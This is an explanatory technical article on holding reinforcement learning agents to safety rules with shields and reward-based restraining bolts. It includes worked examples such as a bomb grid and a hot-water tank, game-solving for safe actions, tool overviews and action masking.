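# Shields and Reward-Based Restraint for Enforcing Safety Automata on Learning Agents

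## Two ways to hold a learning agent to a safety rule

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a building that a robot moves through, a video game, or a water tank with a valve. Trial and error works badly where some errors must never happen, so engineers often want to impose an outside rule, such as "never collide with another drone", and have the agent follow it both while it learns and after it goes into service.

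There are two main ways to enforce a safety rule on a learning agent. A shield blocks or replaces any action that could break the rule before the action takes effect. Reward-based restraint leaves every action open, but rewards the agent for keeping the rule or penalizes it for breaking it. Its best-known form is the restraining bolt. Both methods use a small automaton that tracks whether the agent has broken the rule yet.

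### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A delivery robot on a grid might observe its own cell, move north, and receive a reward of 1 if the new cell is the drop-off point and 0 otherwise.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of states S with a starting state, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s, a, s′) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

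A policy is the agent's way of acting: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The task return is the part of the return that comes from the task, excluding anything a designer has added for the safety rule. It is the natural measure of how much enforcing the rule reduces performance on the task.

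At the start the agent knows neither P nor R, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*). The estimate for a harmful action therefore drops only after the agent has tried something harmful and received the bad reward. This means a penalty cannot prevent the first violation, though early mistakes do no harm if the agent makes them somewhere safe, such as a simulator. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even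 an agent that only takes the actions it currently rates best, without exploring, may still choose an unsafe one.

### Rules that break at a definite moment

A safety rule requires that something bad never happens. More precisely, every run that breaks the rule has a finite initial part that no continuation can repair. Some safety rules concern one moment at a time, like "the water level never falls below 1 liter". Others depend on history, like Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

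A goal that the agent must eventually reach is a different kind of requirement from a safety rule. A drone that must eventually arrive at its destination could circle for ten thousand steps and still arrive on the next one, so no finite record proves that it has failed. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, call such requirements "liveness" properties. Adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety rule. For example, a record of the first 30 minutes is enough to show whether an agent has broken the rule "Reach the target within 30 minutes", which comes from Könighofer and colleagues.

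A device that watches the agent can prevent a safety violation by stepping in no later than the last moment at which a different action would avoid it. An eventual goal has no such moment, so a shield has no single action to forbid. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial solution. The shield keeps the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, for instance because its battery is drained. The designer then relies on an assumption about the agent, such as that it keeps trying random actions, to conclude that the drone will eventually arrive.

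Reward-based restraint has less trouble with goals, since a designer can reward the agent for reaching them. The restraining bolt also uses a logic for finite runs, in which an "eventually" requirement has either been met or failed by the end of an episode. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with the example of a robot at a party. The robot must serve every person exactly one drink and one snack, which includes a goal, and must not serve alcohol to minors, which is a safety rule.

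### A safety automaton for the bomb rule

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the agent's behaviour one step at a time. It has a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set of safe states. The agent follows the rule as long as the automaton stays in the safe states. A violation moves the automaton to an error state that it cannot leave.

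The automaton reads a label, a small set of facts that a labelling function L extracts from the environment's state, rather than the full state. For some rules it also reads the agent's action. The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues needs only three labels: level below 1, level from 1 to 99, and level above 99. The water's temperature does not affect the label, so the automaton does not track it.

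The same authors ran a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with four bombs, under the rule that it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The simplest automaton for this rule takes one input, whether the robot is on a bomb, and counts the consecutive steps it spends there.

| Automaton state | Next state if on a bomb | Next state if off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start; off the bombs) | 1 | 0 |
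| 1 (one step on a bomb) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 (two steps in a row) | error | 0 |
| error | error | error |

Suppose the labels over seven steps are off, on, on, off, on, on, on. The automaton starts in state 0 and moves through 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and error. The robot spends four of the first six steps on a bomb without breaking the rule, because stepping off resets the count. The seventh step breaks the rule, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation.

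Designers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. With G for "at every step", X for "at the next step" and b for "on a bomb", the bomb rule reads

G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b)

This formula means that the robot must be off the bombs at least once in any three consecutive steps. Software can translate any safety formula into an automaton. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture notes by Alechina and Logan, gives the automaton's worst-case size as double exponential in the length of the formula. This can be a problem for a long list of interlocking rules, though not for a rule as short as this one.

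Both methods depend on correct labels. Neufeld and colleagues concede that having a labelling function is a strong assumption in many real settings, and suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection from images, could supply it. If the detector misses a bomb, the automaton stays in state 0 while the robot breaks the rule, so neither a shield nor a penalty is triggered.

### Why the agent needs the automaton's state

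When the robot is on a bomb, it can move one cell or stand still. If it has just arrived, the count is 1 and it may stand still once. If the count is 2, it must leave immediately. A policy that assigns one action to each cell takes the same action in both cases, so if it stands still on the first step, it stands still on every later one. It can follow the rule only by leaving as soon as it arrives, which gives up the second step on the bomb that the rule allows.

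In the terms of the MDP, whether the next step breaks the rule depends on history, and the grid cell does not contain that history. The repair is to give the agent the pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. This pair is the product state. Its transitions follow directly from the two parts:

P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the automaton's next state from q on reading L(s′), and 0 otherwise.

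The environment still moves at random, and the automaton updates deterministically in response. The pair of environment state and automaton state contains everything that matters about the past, so the process is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms apply. The learning table is larger, however. The 81 cells and three safe automaton states make 243 pairs, although most never occur, since a robot off the bombs always has a count of 0. With several rules, the number of pairs is multiplied by the number of states in each additional automaton.

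Shields and restraining bolts both rely on giving the learner extra state. Alshiekh and colleagues assume a learner that accepts the shield's state alongside the environment's. De Giacomo and colleagues have the bolt pass its automaton states to the agent as extra observations, while the labels stay hidden. For example, their party robot never perceives anyone's age, only a signal for how far along the specification is. The extra state is unnecessary for a rule like "never hit a wall", which has a single safe automaton state, provided that the current label also determines the state of the model from which the designer built the shield.

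### Acting on the action or on the reward

Two signals cross between agent and environment at each step that an enforcer can change: the action going out and the reward coming back.

A shield changes the agent's action. If the robot is on a bomb and the count is at 2, the shield rules out standing still and leaves the moves that lead off the bomb. It usually has to look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while it can still stop. To work out how early the shield must act, the designer needs at least a coarse model of how the environment can behave. The designer then uses this model to solve a game between the agent and the environment, which identifies the actions that could leave the agent unable to avoid a violation.

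Reward-based restraint needs no such model. The automaton runs alongside the agent, and the designer attaches a reward or penalty to some of the automaton's states. Training may then teach the agent to follow the rule, but an agent that maximises its return will break it wherever it expects to gain more from the violation than the penalty takes away.

Reward-based restraint makes the rule part of the trained policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) objects that a change in the rule or the environment then requires repeating the whole procedure. A shield treats the policy as a black box, so a designer can replace the shield without changing the policy.

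Könighofer and colleagues list a third family of methods alongside these two. These methods give the agent a separate cost signal and limit the expected total cost, so the average over many runs stays under the limit, but any single run may still break the rule.

### Where the two methods came from

Shields began in hardware design, where engineers often cannot prove that a complex circuit always behaves correctly. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra component that watches the circuit's inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any wrong output. Its example is a traffic light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The full controller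 may also handle sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield only has to enforce these three rules.

A component that always showed red to everyone would satisfy all three requirements, so Bloem and colleagues asked for minimum interference as well as correctness: the shield may change the circuit's output only when it must, and as little as possible. Earlier methods for enforcing rules at run time halted the offending program or delayed its actions until they were known to be harmless. A traffic light can do neither, because it has to show a signal at every instant.

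Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper. Their main addition was a model of the environment, needed because a learning agent's actions have consequences that unfold over many steps, as with the car and the cliff, whereas the traffic rules concern only the lights. They also let the shield act before the agent chooses, by giving the agent a list of safe actions. Könighofer and colleagues place all of this within supervisory control theory, a tradition from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of the controllers beneath it.

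The restraining bolt is named after the *Star Wars* device that owners fit to a droid to limit what it can do, but the bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues only adds rewards. It builds on research, going back to the 1990s, on rewards that depend on a whole history of states. De Giacomo and colleagues added a separation between the authority that imposes the rule and the agent that learns the task. The two can perceive different features of the world, and nobody has to write down how the two sets of features relate.

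Research on both approaches continues. Neufeld and colleagues have combined a version of the restraining bolt that penalizes violations with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, and trained agents to follow rules in Pac-Man. Shielding is much further developed in theory than in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this gap to the effort of writing a formal model and a lack of tools that fit the usual training software.

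### What a builder has to settle

Anyone who has to build or judge such enforcement faces roughly these questions, and the answers to the early ones narrow the later ones.

1. How do a rule and a model of the environment turn into a list of safe actions?
2. Should the shield hand the agent that list before it chooses, or check the choice afterwards?
3. If the rule works through rewards, what should the designer pay or fine, and how much?
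4. What does each method guarantee during training, and what after deployment?
5. How much of the guarantee survives when the model is uncertain, covers only part of the environment, or does not exist?
6. How much task return does the agent give up?
7. Which method suits a given system, and when is it worth running both?
8. How far do the published experiments support the answers?

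## Computing a shield from the rule and a model of the environment

The designer computes the safe actions once, before training starts, from a safety automaton for the rule and a coarse model of the environment. The result is a table that lists, for every situation, the actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation. The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand.

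The tank holds up to 100 liters. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second whenever the inlet valve is open. Each second the agent chooses "open" or "close". A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer does not know, which is why the tank has a learning agent. The safety rule requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve stay in each setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out.

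### The rule as a formula and as an automaton

In linear temporal logic, the rule reads

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

As in the bomb rule, G means "at every step" and each X looks one step further ahead. ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". "Open" and "close" stand for the agent's action at that step. Under the second line, if the action is "open" now and "close" at the next step, it must also be "close" at the two steps after that, so the valve stays closed for at least three seconds. The third line is the same condition for opening.

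The automaton needs six safe states because it only has to track the valve's current setting and whether that setting has lasted one second, two seconds, or at least three. These are open-1, open-2, open-3+, closed-1, closed-2 and closed-3+. Choosing "open" in closed-3+ leads to open-1, the next two "open" actions lead to open-2 and open-3+, and the automaton then stays in open-3+ until the agent closes the valve. Choosing "close" in open-1 or open-2 leads to the error state. The same transitions apply with open and closed swapped.

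A level below 1 or above 99 also leads to the error state, whatever the valve is doing. This makes the automaton one liter stricter at each end than the formula, which accepts 99.5 liters.

### Why the designer has to supply a model

The valve half of the rule needs no model, because the automaton alone shows that closing the valve in open-1 breaks the rule, whatever the water level. The water half does need one. The rule doesn't specify how far the level can rise in a second, so it isn't enough to determine whether the agent may leave the valve open at 98 liters. The agent could find out by trying, but that might cause an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for an approximate model as the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment.

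The shield must also account for how far the level can rise over several seconds, not just one. If the agent opens the valve at 94 liters, the tank is still safe after two seconds but may hold 100 liters after the third, and the rule does not let the agent close the valve before then. The shield therefore has to refuse the action three seconds before the level could reach 100 liters.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a second automaton as the abstraction, with one state for each one-liter band of the water level, 100 in all. Suppose the level is between 50 and 51 liters. After "open", the level changes by inflow minus outflow, which is between 0 and +2 liters, so the next band is the same one or either of the two above it. After "close", it is the same band or the one below. Any other label sends the abstraction to its own error state, which means the water level has changed in a way the model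 rules out. Both automata must read the same input, so the label is now the one-liter band, and each of the rule's three labels is a group of bands.

In general, take an MDP with a labelling function L. An abstraction is a safety automaton with a starting state m₀, a next-state function δ_M and a set of safe states F_M that meets one condition. For every sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … that the MDP can produce, the run

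mᵢ₊₁ = δ_M(mᵢ, aᵢ, L(sᵢ₊₁))

stays in F_M for ever. The condition works in one direction only. The abstraction has to accept everything the real tank can do, but it may also accept things the tank never does. It contains no probabilities, so the designer needs to know only what can happen, and not how often.

Underestimating the inflow can let the tank overflow, while overestimating it restricts the agent more than necessary. Suppose the designer believes that the inflow never exceeds 1 liter per second. The calculation will then allow the agent to open the valve at 95 liters, since 95 + 3 × 1 is only 98, but three seconds at the true maximum of 2 liters per second will put 101 liters into a 100-liter tank. If the designer instead assumes a maximum of 3 liters per second, nothing overflows, but the agent may no longer open the valve above 90 liters. In the extreme case, an abstraction with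 a single state accepts every label after every action. It meets the definition for any environment, but it is useless because the tank might jump to 100 liters at any moment, which leaves the agent no safe action.

### Turning the two automata into a game

The next step is to run the two automata side by side. A state of the safety game is a pair (q, m), where q is the state of the rule's automaton and m is the state of the abstraction. In each round the agent picks an action a, the environment answers with a label ℓ, and both automata move:

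δ_G((q, m), a, ℓ) = (δ(q, a, ℓ), δ_M(m, a, ℓ))

The computation models the environment as an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues describe this as removing the probabilities from the transitions of an MDP and letting an adversary choose among the outcomes. In this worst-case analysis, an outcome with probability one in a million counts as much as the usual one.

In the formal definition of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first and the agent replies. In their diagrams of the tank, as in the lecture notes of Alechina and Logan, the agent moves first, so the label is the level that results from the action. The calculation below uses the agent-first order. Mixing the two orders shifts every threshold by one second of flow.

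Alshiekh and colleagues count a pair (q, m) as safe if q is a safe state of the rule's automaton or m is the abstraction's error state. They include the second condition because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Suppose the level jumps from 50 to 99.5 liters in one second. This breaks the rule, but it also contradicts the abstraction, so the agent wins the game. Without the second condition, the environment could win from anywhere by making a jump that the abstraction rules out, and no action would ever be safe.

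The pairs in which the abstraction has failed can merge into one state, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state because the agent can never lose from there. The pairs in which the rule has failed merge into one error state. Six valve states times 100 bands gives 600 pairs, so the game has 602 states including the two merged ones.

Every action from the paradise state leads back to it, so a shield that reaches it in service allows everything from then on. Suppose the valve jams shut for a few seconds while the agent keeps choosing "open". The level falls into the band below, a transition the abstraction lacks, and the shield never restricts the agent again, even after the valve comes free. Alechina and Logan call this treatment debatable. It is hard to avoid when solving the game, but a builder need not keep it in the running system. The system can detect the contradiction as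 soon as it happens and trigger an alarm or a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues call for this kind of fallback, such as braking or landing, in any system that is outside the winning region.

### Solving the game

A state belongs to the winning region if the agent can stay among the safe states for ever, whatever labels the environment sends. The algorithm finds the winning region by starting with all the safe states and removing the ones that fail:

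W₀ = all safe states

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states g in Wᵢ that have at least one action a for which δ_G(g, a, ℓ) is in Wᵢ for every label ℓ

W₁ contains the states where the agent can stay safe for one more step, W₂ the states where it can stay safe for two, and so on. The sets never grow and the game is finite, so eventually a round removes no states, and the remaining set is the winning region W. In a state of W, the shield allows an action if every label that can follow leads to a state in W.

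Könighofer and colleagues describe the same procedure in terms of a set of dangerous states that grows backwards from the unsafe ones. In their example, a drone flies between buildings in a wind that can push it diagonally. A cell next to a building is dangerous if the wind can blow the drone into the wall whichever move it makes. A cell farther out is dangerous if the wind can force the drone into a dangerous cell. In their grid, the danger zone reaches three moves back.

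For the tank, 588 of the 600 pairs have a level between 1 and 99 liters. The game never reaches the other twelve, because a label outside that range takes it straight to the error state.

The first round removes six of the 588. It removes closed-1 and closed-2 with 1 to 2 liters left, because the agent has to keep the valve closed and the level may drop below 1 liter. It also removes open-1 and open-2 in the two bands between 97 and 99 liters, because the agent has to keep the valve open and the level may pass 99 liters.

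The second round removes three more pairs because they can lead to a pair removed in the first round. These are closed-1 at 2 to 3 liters, and open-1 in the two bands between 95 and 97 liters. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation stops with 579 winning pairs.

| Valve so far | Winning levels (liters) | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| open-1 | 1 to 95 | open |
| open-2 | 1 to 97 | open |
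| open-3+ | 1 to 99 | open if below 97; close if at 4 or above |
| closed-1 | 3 to 99 | close |
| closed-2 | 2 to 99 | close |
| closed-3+ | 1 to 99 | close if at 2 or above; open if below 93 |

Alshiekh and colleagues report two of these limits, no opening above 93 liters and no closing below 4, for the shield their software computed. Both follow from the three-second rule. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, at up to 2 liters per second with nothing flowing out, so the level can rise from 93 liters to 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. Closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, at a loss of up to 1 liter per second, so the level can fall from 4 liters to 4 − 3 × 1 = 1. The limits for leaving the valve as it is depend only on the next second, in which the level can rise from 97 liters to 97 + 2 = 99 or fall from 2 liters to 2 − 1 = 1.

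Every row has at least one safe action at every winning level. When the valve has been closed for three seconds and the level is under 2 liters, the only safe action is to open it. When the valve has been open for three seconds and the level is 97 liters or more, the only safe action is to close it. At levels from 4 to 93 liters, the shield imposes no restrictions beyond the three-second rule, so the agent can look for the cheapest way to run the heater.

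The same arithmetic shows when no shield exists. If the valve had to hold each setting for n seconds, the limits would be 99 − 2n for opening and 1 + n for closing. At n = 49 the opening limit falls to 1 liter, so the agent can never safely open a closed valve, but it cannot keep the valve closed forever either. The algorithm then removes one band after another until the winning region is empty. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical solution in such cases is to relax the requirement. A tighter model may also help if the real flows vary less than the designer assumed.

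### Why the shield never lets the rule break

The proof of correctness that Alshiekh and colleagues give comes down to four steps.

1. The game starts in the winning region W.
2. Every state in W has at least one action that leads back into W whatever label follows, because the algorithm would otherwise have removed the state. The shield's list of safe actions is therefore never empty. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) contains the general form of this fact: outside the region from which one player can force an outcome, the other player always has a move that stays outside.
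3. The agent can only take an action that the shield allows, so the next state is in W as well, and so is every later one.
4. Every state in W is safe. At each step, then, either the rule still holds or the environment has contradicted the abstraction. If the abstraction accepts everything the real environment can do, a contradiction never occurs, and so the rule holds at every step.

The proof does not depend on the reward, the learning algorithm or the stage of training, so it covers every action the agent takes, including the random ones at the start. It does not use the environment's probabilities either, and the tank need not be an MDP as long as its behaviour fits the abstraction.

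The proof rests on several assumptions, and the accuracy of the abstraction is the one most likely to fail. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model, and that a shield offers no protection against a danger the model leaves out. A later section discusses how much of the guarantee holds when the model is wrong. The system must also start in W. A tank that begins at 98 liters with the valve just opened is outside W, and no shield can keep it safe. Finally, the valve must carry out each action, and the label must be correct at every step.

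The label must also arrive on time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, gives a construction for when it does not. If the label is δ steps old, the designer can solve an ordinary safety game whose states combine the old game state with the agent's last δ actions, which the agent remembers. An action is safe if it is safe in every state the system might have reached in the meantime. For a tank whose level sensor lags by one second, the agent would have to stop filling at 95 liters instead of 97, because the reading does not yet include the last second of inflow. The method is exact, but the number of game states grows exponentially with the delay. With two actions and a delay of ten steps, there are roughly 1,000 times as many.

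### Why it forbids no more than it must

A shield that kept the valve permanently in one setting would violate the tank rule, but many overcautious shields would satisfy it. For example, a shield could forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 50 liters. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the minimum interference requirement excludes such shields.

The shield forbids an action after some history only if, in the game, the environment can then force a violation using labels that the abstraction accepts. Any shield that guarantees the rule for every environment fitting the abstraction must also forbid that action. To see why, consider an MDP built from the abstraction, in which all the labels allowed next are equally likely. This MDP fits the abstraction and could have produced the same history. A violation of a safety rule happens after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence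 of allowed labels has positive probability in this MDP. An agent that takes the forbidden action there therefore has a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever it does afterwards.

The shield is computed for all environments that fit the abstraction, so it may forbid actions that would be safe in the agent's actual environment. For example, if a household always draws at least half a liter per second from the real tank, opening the valve at 94 liters would never cause an overflow, but the shield still forbids it. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point about closing the valve at 3 to 4 liters, where the level might stay the same but the abstraction allows it to fall for three seconds. The lecture notes of Alechina and Logan describe a forbidden action as one that "must lead to an unsafe state", but "may lead" is closer for a real tank, because "must" is true only if the environment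 acts to cause a violation.

A designer who finds the shield too strict should look at the abstraction first. The algorithm cannot be loosened safely, because it already computes the single most permissive safe strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* cites the existence of this strategy as a classical result and adds that it needs no memory beyond the current game state, so a lookup table is enough to store the shield.

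### What the calculation costs

Solving the game takes little computation for its size. A simple version of the algorithm rechecks every state in every round, which wastes work when there are many rounds. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes a way to avoid this with counters. When a state drops out, the algorithm follows its incoming transitions backwards and crosses off the actions that could have led there. It counts the crossed-off actions for each state, and a state drops out when it has no actions left. The algorithm looks at each transition once, so its running time is linear in the number of transitions, which is about 3,000 for the tank.

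The difficulty is the number of states, which is the size of the rule's automaton multiplied by the size of the abstraction. The rule's automaton is usually small. Requiring a valve to hold its setting for a minute would increase the number of safe states from six to 120. In the worst case, a long formula can produce a far larger automaton, as the double exponential bound in the first section indicates.

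The abstraction grows much faster, because each additional quantity it tracks multiplies the number of states. A game for five tanks, with 600 pairs each, has 600⁵ states, or about 78 trillion. If the tanks are independent, five separate shields avoid this problem. If they share a limit on total inflow, the designer has to treat them together or find a coarser description.

The main remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The tank's abstraction leaves out energy use, for example, although the agent's reward depends on it. Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block in a field of 480 by 480 pixels. The car's state consists of its position and heading, but the shield uses only which walls are less than 60 pixels away. Computing that shield took 2 seconds on a desktop computer, and computing the tank's took less than one second. Könighofer and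 colleagues also leave the drone's destination out of their model. They report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

Leaving out a feature is safe only if it has no influence on the labels. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) suggests omitting a variable if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only tracks performance, such as a running cost. Omitting any other variable may make the shield unsound. If the tank's heater opened a drain whenever the water got too hot, the temperature would matter. A designer who still wanted to leave it out would have to allow for the level falling at the drain's rate in every state, which would keep the guarantee but restrict the agent more.

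### Continuous states

The one-liter bands work because the tank has one quantity with simple limits on its rate of change. Many systems have several quantities that influence one another, and working out by hand which cell of a grid can lead to which is no longer practical. The tool of Brorholt and colleagues, Uppaal Coshy, automates this step. It divides the state space into rectangular cells and adds a transition from cell C to cell C′ under action a whenever

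some state in C can reach some state in C′ by taking a.

One such pair of states is enough, so the grid model includes everything the real system can do. The tool then runs the same shrinking calculation on the cells. Brorholt and colleagues state a theorem that a shield for the grid is also a shield for the continuous system.

The theorem requires the complete set of transitions, which no algorithm can compute for general nonlinear systems. The tool approximates this set by simulating each action from a regular pattern of sample points in each cell and recording the cells where the simulations end. Simulation can miss transitions but, if the simulator is numerically sound, never adds false ones. The resulting model may therefore omit behavior that the real system allows. An abstraction must include all of that behavior, so the proof of correctness no longer applies.

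Brorholt and colleagues therefore test the finished shield on their running example, a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion by hitting it. In 10,000 simulated runs of two minutes each, the shielded agent never let the ball come to rest. The probability of a violation in one run is therefore below 0.053 percent, with 99 percent confidence. This is good evidence that the shield works, but not a hard guarantee.

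Their measurements also show how the amount of computation grows. The boost converter is a circuit that raises a voltage and must keep it within bounds. In the random walk, the agent must cover a distance before time runs out.

| System | Grid cells | Time to compute the shield | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
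| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |

The boost converter takes longer than the ball, even though its grid is ten times smaller, because its behaviour is much more random and the tool runs 20 simulations from each sample point instead of one. The last column comes from a second algorithm, which merges neighbouring cells with the same safe actions into larger rectangles. The hot-water tank table above likewise replaces hundreds of pairs with a handful of limits. Reducing the shield's size this way helps when a small controller has to hold it in memory.

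The choice of quantities used to describe the state can matter more than the fineness of the grid. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of height and velocity, 1,300 cells were enough and the calculation took 5 seconds. With height and velocity, a grid that is too coarse can leave no safe action.

### Tools

To compute a shield from a discrete model, a designer needs software that finds all the safe actions in each state. Ordinary game solvers may return only a single winning strategy. Pranger and Könighofer point out that the model checkers PRISM and PRISM-games compute strategies but cannot export all the safe actions. Their own program, Tempest, exports the full set. For systems with clocks, Brorholt and colleagues mention Uppaal Tiga, which solves games with real-time constraints.

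*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule language to cover numbers and other data as well as true-or-false labels. A designer can then write a rule like "level < 100" directly, without first dividing the level into bands.

The most convenient entry point for someone who already trains agents in Python is TempestPy, which Pranger and Könighofer released in June 2026. It connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. The user supplies four things:

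- a model of the environment in the PRISM language
- a safety property
- a limit on the acceptable risk
- a short function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model

The library then calculates the risk of every action in every state once before training. To get the kind of shield this section describes, the user models the environment as an opponent and sets the risk limit to zero. Other limits give probabilistic shields. If a state has no action within the limit, TempestPy allows the least risky ones.

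Writing the model is still the hard part. The library automatically generates a PRISM model for MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters, and the model is readable enough to learn from. For any other environment, the user has to write the model. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a conference tutorial, uses another open-source library, MASA-Safe-RL, for supporting components such as environments with labels and monitors that track a rule.

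TempestPy is also restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state of the model individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which handle large sets of states at once.

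## Placing the shield before or after the agent

A preemptive shield acts before the agent, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent, checking its choice and replacing it if it is unsafe. Both rely on the same winning region, so they enforce the rule equally well. They differ in whether the agent or the shield makes the final choice, how much of the learning software the designer has to change, and what the agent learns from steps where the shield intervenes.

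### The loop with a preemptive shield

In the water tank, one step with a preemptive shield runs as follows.

1. The shield is in a game state, such as closed-3+ at 50 to 51 liters. It looks up the safe actions for that state and outputs them as a list, here "open" and "close".
2. The agent observes the environment's state and the shield's state, and picks an action from the list.
3. The environment carries out the action, moves to a new state and returns a reward.
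4. The shield reads the new label and the agent's action, and moves to its next state. If the agent opened the valve and the level rose to 51.4 liters, that state is open-1 at 51 to 52 liters.

The agent makes the final choice at every step, but at 95 liters with the valve closed, the list contains only "close", so the agent must choose it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the result as a new MDP in which each state pairs the environment's state with the shield's, and the unsafe actions are removed.

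### Action masking

Most learning algorithms assume that every action is available in every state. Action masking is the change that makes them respect the shield's list. In Q-learning it affects three places:

- When the agent explores, it draws a random action from the safe ones only.
- When it exploits what it has learned, it takes the safe action with the highest estimate.
- When it updates an estimate, the term max Q(s′, a′) covers only the actions that are safe in the next state.

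The third change is easy to forget. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the tank agent's rewards are all negative because heating uses energy. The agent never takes a forbidden action, so that action's estimate stays at 0, higher than the estimate of any action the agent has tried. If a step has a reward of −1 and leads to a state where the best safe action is worth −5, with γ = 0.9, the correct target is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. Without the mask, the update uses the forbidden action's 0 and gets −1.

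Policy-gradient methods work differently. They train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Here the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

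π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π over the safe actions in s)

where φ is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. If the network outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first action is unsafe, the agent chooses with probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The training update has to use these masked probabilities too, since they produced the data.

Könighofer and colleagues note that masked versions already exist for the popular algorithms deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, a policy-gradient method). A preemptive shield is simple to add to these versions. It can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no masked version, because the designer has to find every place where the algorithm samples, compares or scores actions.

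Continuous actions, such as a motor's thrust, are a further problem because the shield cannot give the agent a list of all the safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the agent's whole range onto the safe range. If thrust runs from 0 to 10 and the safe range is 3 to 7, a choice of 9 becomes 3 + 9 × 0.4 = 6.6. Their formula requires the safe range to have the same center as the full range, which is 5 in this example. A safe range of 2 to 10 must therefore shrink to 2 to 8, and the method does not work for a safe range of 0 to 4 because that range excludes 5.

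### The loop with a post-posed shield

With a post-posed shield, the agent acts first.

1. The agent observes the environment's state, and the shield's state too if it is still learning, and proposes an action.
2. The shield looks up whether the proposal is safe in its current game state.
3. If the proposal is safe, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the shield outputs a safe action instead.
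4. The environment carries out the shield's output and returns a new state and a reward.
5. The shield reads the new label and moves to its next state, using the action that the environment carried out.

Using the proposal in step 5 would be a serious bug. Suppose the valve has been closed for a while at 94.5 liters. The agent proposes "open", and the shield correctly substitutes "close", since 93 liters is the limit for opening. If the shield recorded "open", it would move to open-1, where "open" is the only permitted action, and force the valve open for the next two seconds. The level could reach 98.5 liters. By then the shield would be in open-3+ and would force the valve shut, although it had been open for only two seconds instead of the required three.

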